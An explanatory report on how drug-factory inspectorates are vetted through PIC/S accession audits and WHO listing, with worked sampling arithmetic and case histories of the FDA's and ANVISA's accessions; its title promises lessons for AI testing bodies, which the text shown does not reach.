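# How drug inspectorates are vetted: PIC/S accession, WHO Listed Authorities and what they suggest for AI testing bodies

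## What drug inspectorates do and why other countries check them

A drug inspectorate is the public body, or part of one, that inspects drug factories and acts on what it finds. It usually belongs to the national medicines regulator. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both approves drugs and inspects the factories that make them. Many of those factories are abroad. To assess a foreign factory, a regulator can send its own inspectors or use the findings of another country's inspectors, usually those of the country where the factory is located. Using another country's findings saves a great deal of work, but they are only as reliable as the inspectors who produced them.

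Two international systems help regulators decide whose inspectors to trust. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a non-binding arrangement between inspectorates, audits an inspectorate before admitting it. The World Health Organization (WHO) evaluates national regulators and publishes a list of those that pass.

### A factory inspection

Inspectors judge a factory against good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules it must follow so that every batch has the intended quality. Besides the product itself, the rules cover the condition of the building, equipment calibration, staff training and the reliability of each process, according to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*. Manufacturers may choose their own methods but must keep them up to date, because equipment that was the best available twenty years ago may no longer be good enough.

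GMP requires manufacturers to test finished tablets, but testing destroys the tablets, so they test only a few. The FDA gives the example of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand is defective, the batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, but a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), and the batch will pass. A larger sample would catch more but would also destroy more medicine that patients could have taken. Regulators therefore check how the factory works as well as what it makes. US law treats a drug as "adulterated" if the factory broke the GMP rules, even when the drug itself may be good.

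An inspection of a factory that makes tablets for export follows much the same stages in most countries. WHO's *Quality management system requirements for national inspectorates* (2020) and *Inspection landscape*, from EFPIA, the European federation of research-based drug companies, describe these stages. The inspectorate first adds the visit to its annual workplan. It decides how soon to inspect based on risk, and records what the visit will cover and whether it is routine, a follow-up, or a response to a trigger such as a complaint. Then it usually tells the company when the inspectors are coming and which documents they will want to see.

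On site, the inspectors check whether the equipment suits the job, whether the controls on production are adequate, and whether the company makes the product as described in its application for approval. They write down their observations promptly. Afterwards the lead inspector drafts a report in a fixed format, all the inspectors agree on it, and the inspectorate sends it to the company. The company replies with how it will correct each fault and prevent it from recurring. The inspectors assess that reply before deciding whether the factory complies with GMP. If it does, the inspectorate can issue a GMP certificate. The inspectorate then keeps the factory under surveillance until the next visit, whose date again depends on risk.

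Some inspectors arrive without warning. In EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026), companies reported that China and the FDA make most unannounced visits, and that only the FDA makes them abroad. Announced and unannounced visits had similar outcomes. However, the survey covers research-based manufacturers, and the outcomes might differ for firms with more to hide.

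Few inspections end in outright failure. European inspectorates issued 2,436 GMP certificates in 2025 and only 17 statements of non-compliance, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025*. A statement of non-compliance keeps the site's medicines out of the EU market. More often, the company carries out a plan of corrections agreed with the inspectors. In the United States, the FDA can go to court to seize the drugs or to make the company stop breaking the rules, and it can bring criminal cases.

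The low failure rate may well mean that most factories are sound, but lax inspectors would also issue many certificates. A foreign regulator that sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the factory is sound or the inspection was lenient.

### Too many foreign factories, too many inspectors

At the end of September 2025, the FDA had 13,711 registered drug establishments, 4,816 of them outside the United States, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. Its inspection counts combine drug and medical device makers. Across both groups, the FDA made 992 surveillance and for-cause inspections abroad that year, about one for every 21 of the 20,666 registered foreign establishments. It made another 103 visits abroad related to applications for new or changed products. PIC/S's *GMP Inspection Reliance* (2018), a guidance document for inspectorates, starts from the premise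 that the demand for inspections "far exceeds" what any one authority can manage.

Other factories are inspected too often. A site that exports to many countries may receive inspectors from many regulators in the same year, and many of them will look at the same things, as the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) complained in *The "PIC/S GMP Inspection Reliance Initiative"*. EFPIA says over 80% of foreign inspections overlap in topics. The global industry federation IFPMA makes a stronger claim in *Advancing GMP inspection reliance* (2026), that 80% of inspections at the same site produce redundant findings, with no benefit to patient safety. But inspections that overlap in topics aren't necessarily redundant, because one team can catch what another missed. Both figures also come from companies that would like fewer inspections, although regulators also complain about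 the waste of inspectors' time.

Duplicate inspections have started to decline. EFPIA counted 25% fewer inspections in its 2025 data than in 2015–2019, and for the first time in the survey's 23 years, no new country had started to inspect abroad. Most of the factories in the foreign inspection figures are in Europe, the United States and Singapore, where the local inspectorates already have a strong reputation. Foreign inspections are increasing in India, however, where European inspectorates issued 81 certificates to local sites in 2022 and 135 in 2025, by EMA's count.

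### Reliance and mutual recognition

Regulators have two main ways of using each other's inspections. One is reliance, which means giving weight to another regulator's work while keeping responsibility for one's own decision. It can be one-sided and needs no treaty. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) argues that reliance helps regulators use scarce resources well, because a regulator that does not repeat others' work has more time for tasks only it can do, such as watching its own market and overseeing its local factories.

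PIC/S's 2018 guidance shows what reliance looks like in practice. Suppose that a regulator wants to approve imports from the tablet factory without going there. It begins with the inspectorate of the country where the factory stands, the host inspectorate, and satisfies itself that this inspectorate is capable. Only then does it turn to the factory. It obtains the GMP certificate or the latest inspection report, and it may ask the company for more, such as its reply to the inspectors' findings or news of a change of ownership. If the papers are in order, the default is that nobody travels. Several things can overturn that default:

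- the company does not supply the information;
- the factory has no inspection history, or no licence from the host inspectorate;
- the certificate does not cover the product in question;
- some other regulator has refused to approve the site.

The regulator writes down its reasons either way. It also keeps the factory in its inspection programme and reviews the decision periodically, for instance once a year.

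Mutual recognition is a formal agreement by which regulators accept each other's inspection results. IFPMA describes it as reliance turned into a legal obligation. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) lists EU agreements with the United States, Japan, Canada, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand, and a similar one with Israel. But each side normally keeps the right to inspect a particular factory as an exception, if it gives its reasons, and an agreement may leave out whole classes of product. The EU and the United States, for example, are still working towards including vaccines in theirs.

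Agreements of this kind take a lot of negotiating, and they tend to join regulators that already trusted each other. In the 2025 fiscal year the FDA recognised 393 inspections by foreign regulators, 368 of them in the EU and 25 in the United Kingdom. It recognised none in China or India, where it made 435 surveillance and for-cause inspections of its own. Coverage may be starting to extend to more countries. Since 1 October 2025 the EU has also been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries, so one FDA inspection of an Indian factory could serve both markets.

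### Who judges the inspectorate

An inspectorate judges factories, and another body judges the inspectorate. People often confuse the two judgments. A GMP certificate is a verdict on a factory, while PIC/S membership reflects a verdict on an inspectorate. PIC/S's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that PIC/S itself inspects no factories, issues no GMP certificates and keeps no list of companies that comply. A company that boasts of a "PIC/S-certified" plant can only mean that an inspectorate belonging to PIC/S has certified it.

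An inspector judges a factory by its machines, records and staff, while an auditor judges an inspectorate by the law behind it and how it trains its people and plans its visits. The WHO expects inspectors to be free of commercial and financial pressure and outside the control of the drug industry, and the inspectorate to keep their declarations of conflicts of interest up to date. The inspectorate should also audit its own operations at least once a year. An inspectorate could meet all these requirements on paper and still miss a dangerous factory, which is one reason PIC/S sends a delegation to watch an applicant's inspectors at work before it admits the applicant.

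### PIC/S: a treaty and a looser Scheme

PIC/S grew out of a treaty called the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention. The ten countries of the European Free Trade Association, including the United Kingdom, Sweden and Switzerland, created it in October 1970 and agreed to recognise each other's inspections. The treaty took effect in May 1971 and was the world's first mutual recognition agreement on GMP inspections, according to Graberg (2011), in *Inside PIC/S*. Eight more countries joined over the next two decades, ending with Australia in January 1993.

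European law then kept new countries from joining the Convention. Several parties to the Convention were EU members, but they could not conclude agreements with countries that wanted to join because the European Commission was not a party, as the Indian export council Pharmexcil explains. On 2 November 1995 the members got round this by setting up the Scheme, a non-binding arrangement between inspectorates rather than a treaty between states. The Convention and the Scheme still run in parallel, and the name PIC/S strictly covers both, but all newcomers since then have joined the Scheme. PIC/S adopted a revised text of the Scheme, with more emphasis on reliance, on 2 November 2026. The Scheme has 57 members, called participating authorities. Jordan's became the 57th on 1 January 2026.

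PIC/S members have "no obligation whatsoever to accept inspection results" from one another, according to the PIC/S brochure. Some must accept each other's certificates under separate laws or agreements: France and Poland under EU law, Canada and the EU countries under their mutual recognition agreement, and Australia and Switzerland under the old Convention.

The lack of any obligation has helped the Scheme grow. According to ISPE, Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, saw it as a key advantage over mutual recognition because a regulator can share information with the others and still keep complete control over what it lets into the country. It also leaves members free to distrust each other's inspection reports, and some do, according to a PIC/S survey of its members described in the trade-press summary *PIC/S publishes Annual Report for 2022*. IFPMA blames repeat inspections abroad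 mostly on legal constraints rather than on worries about quality. Such constraints are probably one reason, since some inspectorates have internal rules that call for a visit of their own at least every five years, but the survey suggests that distrust is another.

Admission to PIC/S still affects whether other regulators rely on an inspectorate. Under the PIC/S guidance on reliance, a regulator can confirm that a host inspectorate is capable by checking that it is on the list of participating authorities. An inspectorate not on the list must have been assessed, typically within the last five years. Regulators outside PIC/S may use the list in the same way. If PIC/S admits an inspectorate by mistake, countries that had no part in the decision and never assessed the inspectorate themselves may therefore rely on it.

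### The WHO's two roles

The WHO judges both factories and regulators. Its prequalification programme assesses medicines and vaccines and inspects the sites that make them, so that UN agencies such as UNICEF know which products they can safely buy for countries with limited access to good medicines. The WHO organises these assessments and inspections, although it is not a regulatory body (WHO, 2018). National regulators can rely on its findings much as they rely on each other's, but each still decides for itself whether to approve the product.

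The WHO also advises countries on which regulators' work they can rely on. According to its draft guidance, *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), it has promoted reliance in some form since 1969, when it introduced a certification scheme for medicines in international trade. For years it advised countries through a list of "stringent regulatory authorities", which was based mainly on membership of a harmonisation body. It is now replacing that list with one of regulators whose performance it has evaluated itself.

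## How PIC/S audits an applicant inspectorate

Before PIC/S admits an inspectorate, auditors from existing members read the applicant's laws and procedures, visit its offices and watch its inspectors at work in factories. PIC/S's *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025), in force since 1 January 2025, describe each step. The process takes years. Jordan's Food and Drug Administration, for example, submitted its complete application in January 2021, received the auditors in April 2025 and joined in January 2026, according to PIC/S (2026).

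### From application to admission

An inspectorate that is unsure whether it is ready can start with pre-accession, an optional introduction to what PIC/S expects. PIC/S's *Guidelines for the Pre-Accession Procedure* (2025) recommend it to inspectorates that lack a suitable quality system, do not apply the PIC/S GMP guide or an equivalent, or have not regularly taken part in PIC/S training. A rapporteur from a member authority leads the process. The inspectorate's staff complete an online module and a quiz about the audit checklist, and the rapporteur then questions them on the checklist's critical parts. Pre-accession normally takes two years and can last four at most. The rapporteur does not review the inspectorate's analysis of its own gaps, because PIC/S does not want to act as a consultant. An inspectorate can therefore complete pre-accession without having closed its gaps, as long as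 its staff understand what the audit will require.

The application consists of a questionnaire, a self-assessment against the audit checklist, and supporting documents. In PIC/S's *Questionnaire for Competent Authorities to be Used for Assessment, Reassessment and Self-Evaluation* (2022), the applicant states how many inspectors it employs, what they inspect and how often. It also states whether inspectors work from a checklist or decide for themselves how to inspect, and whether it can act against a factory on their findings alone or must first prove that a product is deficient. The supporting documents include the national legislation, the quality manual, the inspection procedure, the names of the inspectors and statistics on past inspections. Nearly all of the application must be in English.

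If several authorities share the work of regulating factories, they must apply together and state who does what. An Armenian agency applied on its own in 2017, and in 2023 the PIC/S Committee, on which all the participating authorities sit, told it to prepare a new application jointly with the country's other GMP authorities, according to PIC/S's *2023 Annual Report* (2024).

The application fee was 24,000 Swiss francs in 2025. Applicants also pay an annual fee and the audit team's travel costs, including those of one trainee auditor. The assessment starts only when the file is complete and the applicant has paid the application fee.

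The Committee then appoints a rapporteur, at least one co-rapporteur and, for the observed inspections, further team members. Its Sub-Committee on Compliance, which plans and reviews all PIC/S audits, advises it on these appointments. The team studies the documents and asks for whatever is missing. If the applicant skipped pre-accession and does not understand the basic requirements, the rapporteur can send it through pre-accession first.

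Once the Committee considers the information sufficient, the applicant invites the team for a visit. The applicant and the team leader draw up the programme together. The visit begins with a presentation of no more than an hour by the applicant's management. The team then meets the inspectors, examines the quality system and checks whether staff follow the procedures the applicant submitted. It also observes inspections of drug factories. The main text of the guidelines requires observed inspections at "one or more" firms, while the annex on the visit calls for two or more inspections. The visit is short; the one to Saudi Arabia in March 2023 lasted five days.

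From here the audit resembles an inspection of a factory, but the inspectorate is the one being inspected. The auditors hold a closing meeting, agree on a preliminary report and send it to the applicant, which replies with a plan of corrective and preventive actions. The auditors evaluate the plan and write a final report that recommends accepting or rejecting the application. The Sub-Committee on Compliance and the rapporteur must agree on the final report before it goes to the Committee.

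The Committee can admit the applicant straight away or make admission conditional on a follow-up visit. If it has more serious doubts, it can postpone its decision until auditors have made a follow-up visit, or tell the applicant to address the concerns before auditors return. Admission requires the consent of every participating authority, so any of the 57 members can veto it. They decide in a session that applicants and guests do not attend. PIC/S can admit an inspectorate that has not finished its corrections, because new members must keep reporting on them after they join.

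### Time limits and shortcuts

An application should take no more than six years from the date PIC/S accepts it as complete. After that, the Committee should reject it unless the members agree by consensus on an exception. The Committee may invite a rejected applicant to start again. An applicant can ask for "clock-stops" totalling up to 12 months, for instance because its parliament has passed a new medicines law, but it still pays the annual fee. An applicant that goes through a major reorganisation, such as a merger or the departure of most of its inspectors, has to apply again.

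The Committee can also freeze an application when a pandemic, a war or a travel restriction makes the visit impossible. A frozen applicant pays no annual fee and does not have to attend meetings. The freeze can last up to six years, and the applicant must then show that the process can resume. Russia's application has been frozen since 2022.

Some applicants can avoid the visit. If two member authorities have assessed the applicant under other programmes within the past five years, the Committee may rely on their reports, including those on observed inspections. The rapporteur then reviews those reports in place of a visit, although the Committee can still order a follow-up visit to check corrections. Bulgaria received a shortened assessment because it had already undergone an EU audit in 2017. Auditors still visited it in February 2023, after a delay caused by the pandemic, on a joint mission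 for PIC/S, the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada.

### The checklist and its Canadian origin

Health Canada (the Canadian health ministry), PIC/S and the EU audit inspectorates with essentially the same checklist. Health Canada wrote the original to evaluate inspectorates before signing mutual recognition agreements with their countries, and the current version is its *Mutual Recognition Agreement Evaluation Guide of Good Manufacturing Practices Compliance Programs* (2021). PIC/S adapted it for applicants and members. According to Citeline's *PIC/S Interprets Checklist For Auditing Drug GMP Inspectorates*, the EU uses it in its Joint Audit Programme, which covers inspectorates in the European Economic Area. The PIC/S and Canadian versions differ only in details, such as whether auditors look at the inspectorate's files to judge what it does after an inspection.

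The version that PIC/S (2022) uses has 11 components, from legislation to the surveillance of medicines on the market. These divide into 38 sub-components, which contain 78 indicators, the items that auditors judge. (Strictly there are 77, since PIC/S merged indicator 26 into indicator 27 and kept the old numbering.) Thirteen of the sub-components are empty headings, nearly all because PIC/S moved their content elsewhere. PIC/S rates 8 of the other 25 as critical, 14 as very important and 3 as important. The critical ones contain 48 of the 78 indicators.

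| Critical sub-component | What auditors look for | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Empowering legislation | Legal powers over factories, and legal duties on companies | 21 |
| Details and scope of GMP | Up-to-date rules that cover every part of manufacturing | 2 |
| Procedure for conducting inspections | Inspectors follow a set procedure and examine what matters | 5 |
| Non-compliance management | Written notices, recalls, withdrawn certificates, seizures, prosecutions | 5 |
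| Alert mechanisms | Warnings about defective medicines pass quickly between authorities | 1 |
| Access to laboratories | Qualified laboratories for official testing | 3 |
| Consumer complaint system | The authority records complaints and investigates them | 4 |
| Quality management system | The inspectorate audits and reviews its own work | 7 |

The laboratory requirement alone can delay a visit. Jordan's had to wait until the country's official medicines laboratory completed its accreditation.

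Auditors can judge an indicator by reviewing documents, visiting the inspectorate, visiting its laboratory or observing an inspection. The checklist specifies which of these methods to use for each indicator, and it often specifies more than one.

| Method | Indicators it reaches | Indicators that depend on it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | 60 | 31 |
| Visit to the inspectorate | 32 | 4 |
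| Visit to the laboratory | 15 | 0 |
| Observed inspection | 13 | 7 |

Auditors assess 31 indicators from documents alone, including all 21 on legislation. This is reasonable for legislation, since reading a law shows whether it grants a power. Auditors use observed inspections for only 13 indicators, but these include most of the indicators on the quality of inspectors' judgment. For example, auditors rely on observation alone to decide whether inspectors assess the critical stages of manufacturing and whether they change their plan when they find something unexpected. Only one of the eight critical sub-components, the procedure for conducting inspections, involves watching inspectors at work.

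### Four indicators in practice

The checklist is brief. PIC/S describes it as covering the "what" and leaves the "how" to other documents. One of these, an interpretation guide (PIC/S, 2020), suggests how auditors should judge each indicator and what evidence they might accept. Indicators 4, 31, 41 and 47 show how much the kind of judgment varies.

Indicator 4 requires inspectors to have the legal authority to enter, at any reasonable time, any place where companies make, import or export medicines or their active ingredients. The auditor checks that the legislation also covers packaging, storage and testing sites. Because companies sometimes physically keep inspectors out, the auditor also checks whether inspectors can call on the police or customs, and whether a document sets out how the inspectorate works with them. Two competent auditors would probably reach the same answer. However,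 the indicator covers only the legal power to enter, so an inspectorate could meet it without ever having forced entry to a factory.

Under indicator 31, the auditor judges whether the inspectorate has enough inspectors for its inspection programme. PIC/S sets no ratio of inspectors to factories, so the auditor compares the inspections planned for each inspector with those completed, and treats a large number of overdue inspections as a possible sign of understaffing. At the inspectorate, the auditor checks whether each person's workload is reasonable, given that inspectors also write reports and often have other duties. If an inspectorate planned 200 inspections last year and completed 140, the auditor would want to know why 60 are outstanding and when the inspectorate will do them. An inspectorate could hide a shortage of inspectors by planning only 140 inspections, so the auditor also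 has to check, under indicator 35, that the intervals between inspections reflect the risk at each site.

Under indicator 41, auditors check whether the inspectorate's verdict on a company matches what its inspectors found. PIC/S prefers auditors to judge this on the inspections they observed, but they may use recent reports instead. If the inspectors list several serious faults and the inspectorate still declares the factory compliant, the auditor should object. This helps catch an inspectorate that is lenient with favoured companies after the visit. It is much less useful for catching inspectors who overlook faults, because a team that misses a contaminated production line will report only minor findings, and a favourable verdict will match them.

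The auditor has to be in the factory to judge indicator 47, whether the depth of the inspection is appropriate. The auditor watches whether the inspectors pursue significant problems and pass quickly over trivial ones, rather than working through a checklist and giving every finding equal weight. For example, the inspectors might notice that an operator has corrected a temperature record by hand. Good inspectors might ask for the original data and look for similar corrections in other batches, while weaker ones might note an untidy record and move on. No document specifies how far they should go, so the auditor has to judge from their own experience as an inspector, and two auditors could well disagree.

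### No published pass mark

PIC/S auditors decide whether each indicator is "fulfilled/equivalent" and do not give the applicant a score. The checklist defines equivalent as "not necessarily identical, but leading to the same result", which allows for different legal systems but leaves a lot to the auditors' judgement. The labels "critical" and "very important" show auditors where to concentrate, but the accession guidelines, the checklist and its interpretation guide contain no rule that an applicant fails if it misses one critical indicator, or any given number of indicators. The guidelines leave the format of the audit report to a separate PIC/S document.

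An application can formally fail in only a few ways: the applicant runs out of time, the auditors recommend rejection, or a single member withholds its consent. If the outcome is negative, the Committee explains its reasons to the applicant at a hearing and may encourage it to apply again.

Weak applicants seem to be delayed rather than rejected. In 2023, PIC/S worked on six applications, not counting Russia's, which was frozen. It admitted Bulgaria and Saudi Arabia, told Armenia to reapply jointly and continued with the other three. It rejected none of them over the findings of an on-site audit. This may mean the system works well, since an applicant with a list of faults and six years to correct them has every reason to do so, but lenient audits would produce the same record.

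### Would the audit catch poor inspectors?

The most direct test of whether an inspectorate finds unsafe factories would compare its conclusions with evidence it did not produce. Auditors could reinspect some factories without seeing the inspectorate's reports, then compare the results. They could also list the serious product defects of the past few years and look up what the inspectorate had concluded about each factory beforehand. None of the 78 indicators requires either comparison.

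A few indicators come close to checking whether inspectors miss problems. Under indicator 39, auditors watch what the inspectors notice, when they notice it and what they ask, so an experienced auditor may well see a fault that the inspectors miss. Indicator 49 requires someone in the inspectorate to review the findings before the report goes to the company, but that person usually has only the inspectors' account to go on. Other indicators connect product defects to inspections. For example, when an official laboratory finds that a medicine fails its specification, it has to tell the inspectorate, which follows up with the manufacturer. Inspectors should also have access to earlier complaints when they prepare for a visit. These connections help inspectors decide where to look next, but they do not involve checking whether the last inspection should have caught the problem.

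Performance measures have the same gap. Indicator 74 requires the inspectorate to have them, and the interpretation guide's examples are the time taken to issue a report and the share of planned inspections carried out. An inspectorate could do well on both by inspecting quickly and carelessly.

Auditors who wanted to check an inspectorate's verdicts against later defects would already have much of the material, because the checklist requires archives of inspection reports, recalls and defect investigations. The results would be rough, since well-run factories occasionally make a bad batch and problems at badly run ones can go unnoticed for years. But if most of an inspectorate's serious recalls came from factories it had recently passed without major findings, the auditors would have good reason to examine its inspections more closely.

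Without such comparisons, the best evidence of the inspectors' skill comes from the observed inspections, and there are very few of them. If an inspectorate does a share p of its inspections badly and auditors observe n inspections chosen at random, the probability that they see no bad ones is (1 − p)^n. If 30% of inspections are bad, auditors who observe two will see no bad ones about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). They would need to observe nine to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad inspection, or 29 if only 10% were bad.

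Even these figures overstate how well the audit detects bad inspections, because they assume that auditors always recognise one and that inspectors behave as usual. Inspectors who know that foreign colleagues are watching will probably prepare more thoroughly. If that reduces the share of bad inspections from 30% to 10% while the auditors are present, the inspectorate's chance of getting through two inspections rises to 0.81. The inspections are also not a random sample. The factories should be "representative", but the applicant helps to draw up the programme and can be expected to put forward capable people. Choosing the same inspectors for both visits weakens the audit further. If the bad work all comes from 30% of the inspectors, and one inspector picked at random leads both inspections, the auditors learn almost nothing new from the second and the probability of getting through is about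 0.7.

The PIC/S interpretation guide suggests that auditors checking qualifications and training records might pick the files of the inspectors assigned to the observed inspections. This lets them compare an inspector's training with their performance, but if the applicant has sent its best inspectors, the auditors also see the best files.

Defenders of the audit can reply that it doesn't rely on observed inspections alone. Auditors also examine how the inspectorate trains its staff, plans its visits, reviews reports and follows up on faults, just as GMP inspectors check more than the finished tablets. If those systems work, most inspections should be sound, including the ones auditors don't observe.

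Records also partly solve the sampling problem, because reading a report takes far less time than accompanying an inspection. If 30% of an inspectorate's past reports contained a visible flaw, such as a favourable verdict despite serious findings, auditors who read 20 reports at random would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the problem (0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008). The files would also show a missing legal power, a backlog of inspections or a habit of never checking on corrections, whoever was on duty during the visit.

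This reply is convincing for faults that show up in documents, but much weaker for the fault importing countries should fear most, an inspector who fails to notice a danger. The inspection report may be punctual, well organised and free of contradictions because the factory's worst problem is missing from it. Training records and internal review make this less likely, but auditors cannot use them to measure how often it happens. By observing inspections, auditors can find a weakness that nearly all the inspectors share, such as a rigid checklist approach, but they will often miss one that only some have.

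Observing more inspections would be expensive, and rejecting applicants over a single poor one would be unfair. An inspectorate that does 10% of its inspections badly has a 19% chance of doing at least one badly when auditors observe two. The Committee can ask for corrections and a second visit, which is probably a better response to such noisy evidence. Existing inspection reports may be a cheaper source of evidence. Drug companies complain that several countries inspect the same factory within a few months, and the reports from such inspections serve as independent checks on one another. PIC/S could ask applicants for these reports and compare them, although the factory may have changed between visits.

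### Reassessment after admission

An inspectorate can also decline after it joins. It may lose experienced staff, or its country's drug industry may outgrow it. PIC/S therefore set up the Joint Reassessment Programme in 2000 to audit its members regularly. Members go through the same procedures as applicants and fill in the same questionnaire and checklist. The Sub-Committee on Compliance can also consider reassessing a member early in response to news from an inspectorate.

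More than ten years can pass before PIC/S reassesses a new member. Japan's medicines agency joined in July 2014 and had its first reassessment in March 2025, according to PMDA's *GMP/GCTP Annual Report FY 2024*. Taiwan joined in January 2013, as the trade-press notice *News from the PIC/S* announced, and auditors came to reassess it in late 2023.

The pandemic explains some of the delay. It held up Indonesia's reassessment, due in 2020, and PIC/S did not appoint the audit team until November 2023. South Africa's reassessment had been postponed several times since 2019, partly at the request of the South African authority. PIC/S and the authority agreed in 2020 to begin remotely, and the authority sent in its documents in September 2021. Then the rapporteur stepped down because of other commitments, and at the end of 2023 the visit still had no date. Both countries remained full members during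 the delays, and a regulator checking the membership list could not have told them from a member that PIC/S had just audited.

Little is public about the results of reassessments. The PIC/S annual report for 2023 describes six, including one of the American FDA, but gives mainly dates and auditors' names. Taiwan's regulator, the TFDA, reported that its GMP system had passed in 2024, and Japan's PMDA reported favourable feedback from the auditors, but an authority with poor results would have less reason to publicise them. PIC/S monitors corrections by members under reassessment, so auditors evidently find some faults, but its account of the six reassessments mentions no failure or suspension.

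PIC/S treats its own reassessments and the EU's audits as equivalent. The two programmes use the same tools and sometimes share a visit, as they did in Bulgaria. This saves auditors and inspectorates much work, but an inspectorate approved by PIC/S, the EU and Canada may have passed essentially one test. If the checklist doesn't directly measure whether inspectors find what they should, all three approvals have that weakness.

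### Inspectors auditing inspectors

PIC/S has no auditing staff of its own for this work, so members lend it their inspectors. Before an applicant is admitted, the auditors check that it will have the money to help assess others. The great advantage of peer review is expertise. Someone who has inspected factories for twenty years can tell whether a colleague is asking the right questions. Indicators such as 47 require that judgment, which a professional auditor from another field could hardly make. The auditors also take home ideas for improving their own inspectorates.

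PIC/S relies on people with other jobs to assess applicants. It cites limited resources for this work as one reason for separating pre-accession from accession. Changes of personnel can also interrupt an audit, as happened with South Africa's. When the rapporteur for Azerbaijan's pre-accession left her agency in Ukraine at the end of 2021, PIC/S asked her to continue the review.

Peer review also gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because officials from the authority they are assessing may later assess their own. In November 2023 PIC/S appointed a Taiwanese official to lead the reassessment of Indonesia, days after auditors visited Taiwan for its own reassessment. It put FDA officials on the teams for Japan and South Korea while the FDA was awaiting reassessment. The chair of the Sub-Committee on Compliance, a Danish official, was also the rapporteur for Jordan and South Africa. Since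 the sub-committee reviews the rapporteurs' reports, he would be reviewing his own unless he stepped aside. None of this shows that anyone was lenient, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a small profession. PIC/S reduces the risk by drawing each team from several countries and by requiring the whole membership to agree on admissions.

A member's willingness to use its veto depends on how much a mistaken admission would harm it. Members that intend to rely on the newcomer's inspections have good reason to be strict. But membership doesn't oblige anyone to rely on those inspections, so an authority with doubts can vote for admission, avoid a diplomatic quarrel and continue to send its own inspectors. Countries outside PIC/S that rely on the membership list have no vote and may not have inspectors of their own to send.

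## Four applications to PIC/S: the United States, Brazil, Russia and China

The United States, Brazil, Russia and China have all applied to join PIC/S. PIC/S admitted the FDA after a little over five years, and Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, after more than ten. It froze Russia's application in 2022 and has not yet decided on China's. In all four countries, inspectors work from many offices or for several authorities, and such an applicant has to show that they all work to the same standard.

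### The United States

The FDA applied on 16 September 2005, according to PIC/S's *Annual Report 2005*. The PIC/S Committee chose the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, to co-ordinate the assessment, with six experts from other member authorities. Auditors first visited nearly four years later.

The FDA spent much of that time on its paperwork. "We did not know how to approach this as an Agency," the FDA's Brenda Holman told an industry association, as quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA joins PIC/S after 5 year review* (2011). Each division completed and submitted its own part of the application separately, and sorting out the parts took several years. The PIC/S questionnaire is meant to show how one inspectorate works, but the FDA's first answer in effect described several.

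The FDA also worked differently from most existing members. Margaret Hamburg, then its commissioner, said comparing its system with theirs took a lot of work because the FDA's system was not like the European one (Schmitt, 2011, *FDA's membership of PIC/S*). PIC/S asks only for equivalence, so the FDA did not have to copy European practice. But for each indicator on the checklist, someone had to work out which American rule or procedure served the same purpose, and then convince the auditors.

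The auditors visited the FDA for two working weeks in August 2009. According to PIC/S's *Annual Report 2009*, they assessed its headquarters and regional offices, and FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg told them that joining was a priority. By the end of the visit, they thought the FDA could easily fix the remaining problems.

The auditors' written report, in January 2010, identified gaps on about a quarter of the checklist's 89 indicators, or roughly 22. Joey Gouws, a South African official who was then second deputy chair of PIC/S, gave this figure in Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Obtains Sought-After PIC/S Membership* (2011). It is compatible with the auditors' optimism, because an inspectorate can close many gaps by writing down what its staff already do.

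The only obstacle Gouws describes in detail is that the FDA found it hard to run one quality management system across its headquarters and its field offices around the country. The office responsible for inspections alone had more than 3,000 employees. If two field offices both inspect well but train inspectors and grade faults differently, a foreign regulator can't assume that a report from one means the same as a report from the other.

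The quality system probably does not explain all the gaps. The current checklist has seven quality-system indicators, so if the 2009 version was similar, about two-thirds of the gaps must have been in other areas. Some of those gaps, such as training records that differed between offices, may have had the same cause.

The FDA had about seven months to make corrections before the auditors returned to Washington for a week in August 2010. They then recommended admission. PIC/S's *Annual Report 2010* (2011) records that the Committee noted the FDA's "remarkable commitment to comply with all PIC/S requirements". The FDA became the 38th member on 1 January 2011. It may still have had corrections to finish, since the Committee noted a commitment to comply rather than compliance.

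The FDA's accession therefore took years mainly because the agency was large and had developed outside the European tradition. Nothing public suggests that the auditors thought its inspectors were bad at finding faults, but the auditors had little chance to judge. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, they observed two local inspections, which could hardly have shown whether inspectors in offices across a continent worked to the same standard. The auditors had to rely on the quality system for that, which may be why its weaknesses mattered so much.

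Some European companies hoped that the FDA would stop inspecting factories in PIC/S countries once it joined. Schmitt wrote that the FDA kept inspecting them but began to look more closely at other authorities' findings. Hamburg described how the FDA blocked a company's active ingredient from entering the United States without ever having inspected the factory. It relied entirely on information from the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines, a PIC/S partner organisation. Before acting, FDA staff obtained the inspection report and questioned the inspectors, so they were trusting this particular inspection and not just the directorate's reputation.

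### Brazil

ANVISA applied on 30 July 2010, and the Committee appointed two rapporteurs and a co-rapporteur. They could not start because most of the documents were in Portuguese. In November, PIC/S (2010) announced that it had asked ANVISA for more information. According to *News from the PIC/S*, the Committee was discussing an evaluation report on Brazil by about the end of 2012. Brazil became a member on 1 January 2021.

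Brazil's application took ten years and five months, well over the normal six-year limit. The six years are counted only from when the file is complete, so the translation problem would have postponed the deadline, but hardly by four years. Brazil must also have received extra time or started again. Iran took almost nine years, applying in April 2009 and joining in January 2018, as PIC/S (2017) announced. In 2010 its rapporteur had been waiting a year for documents.

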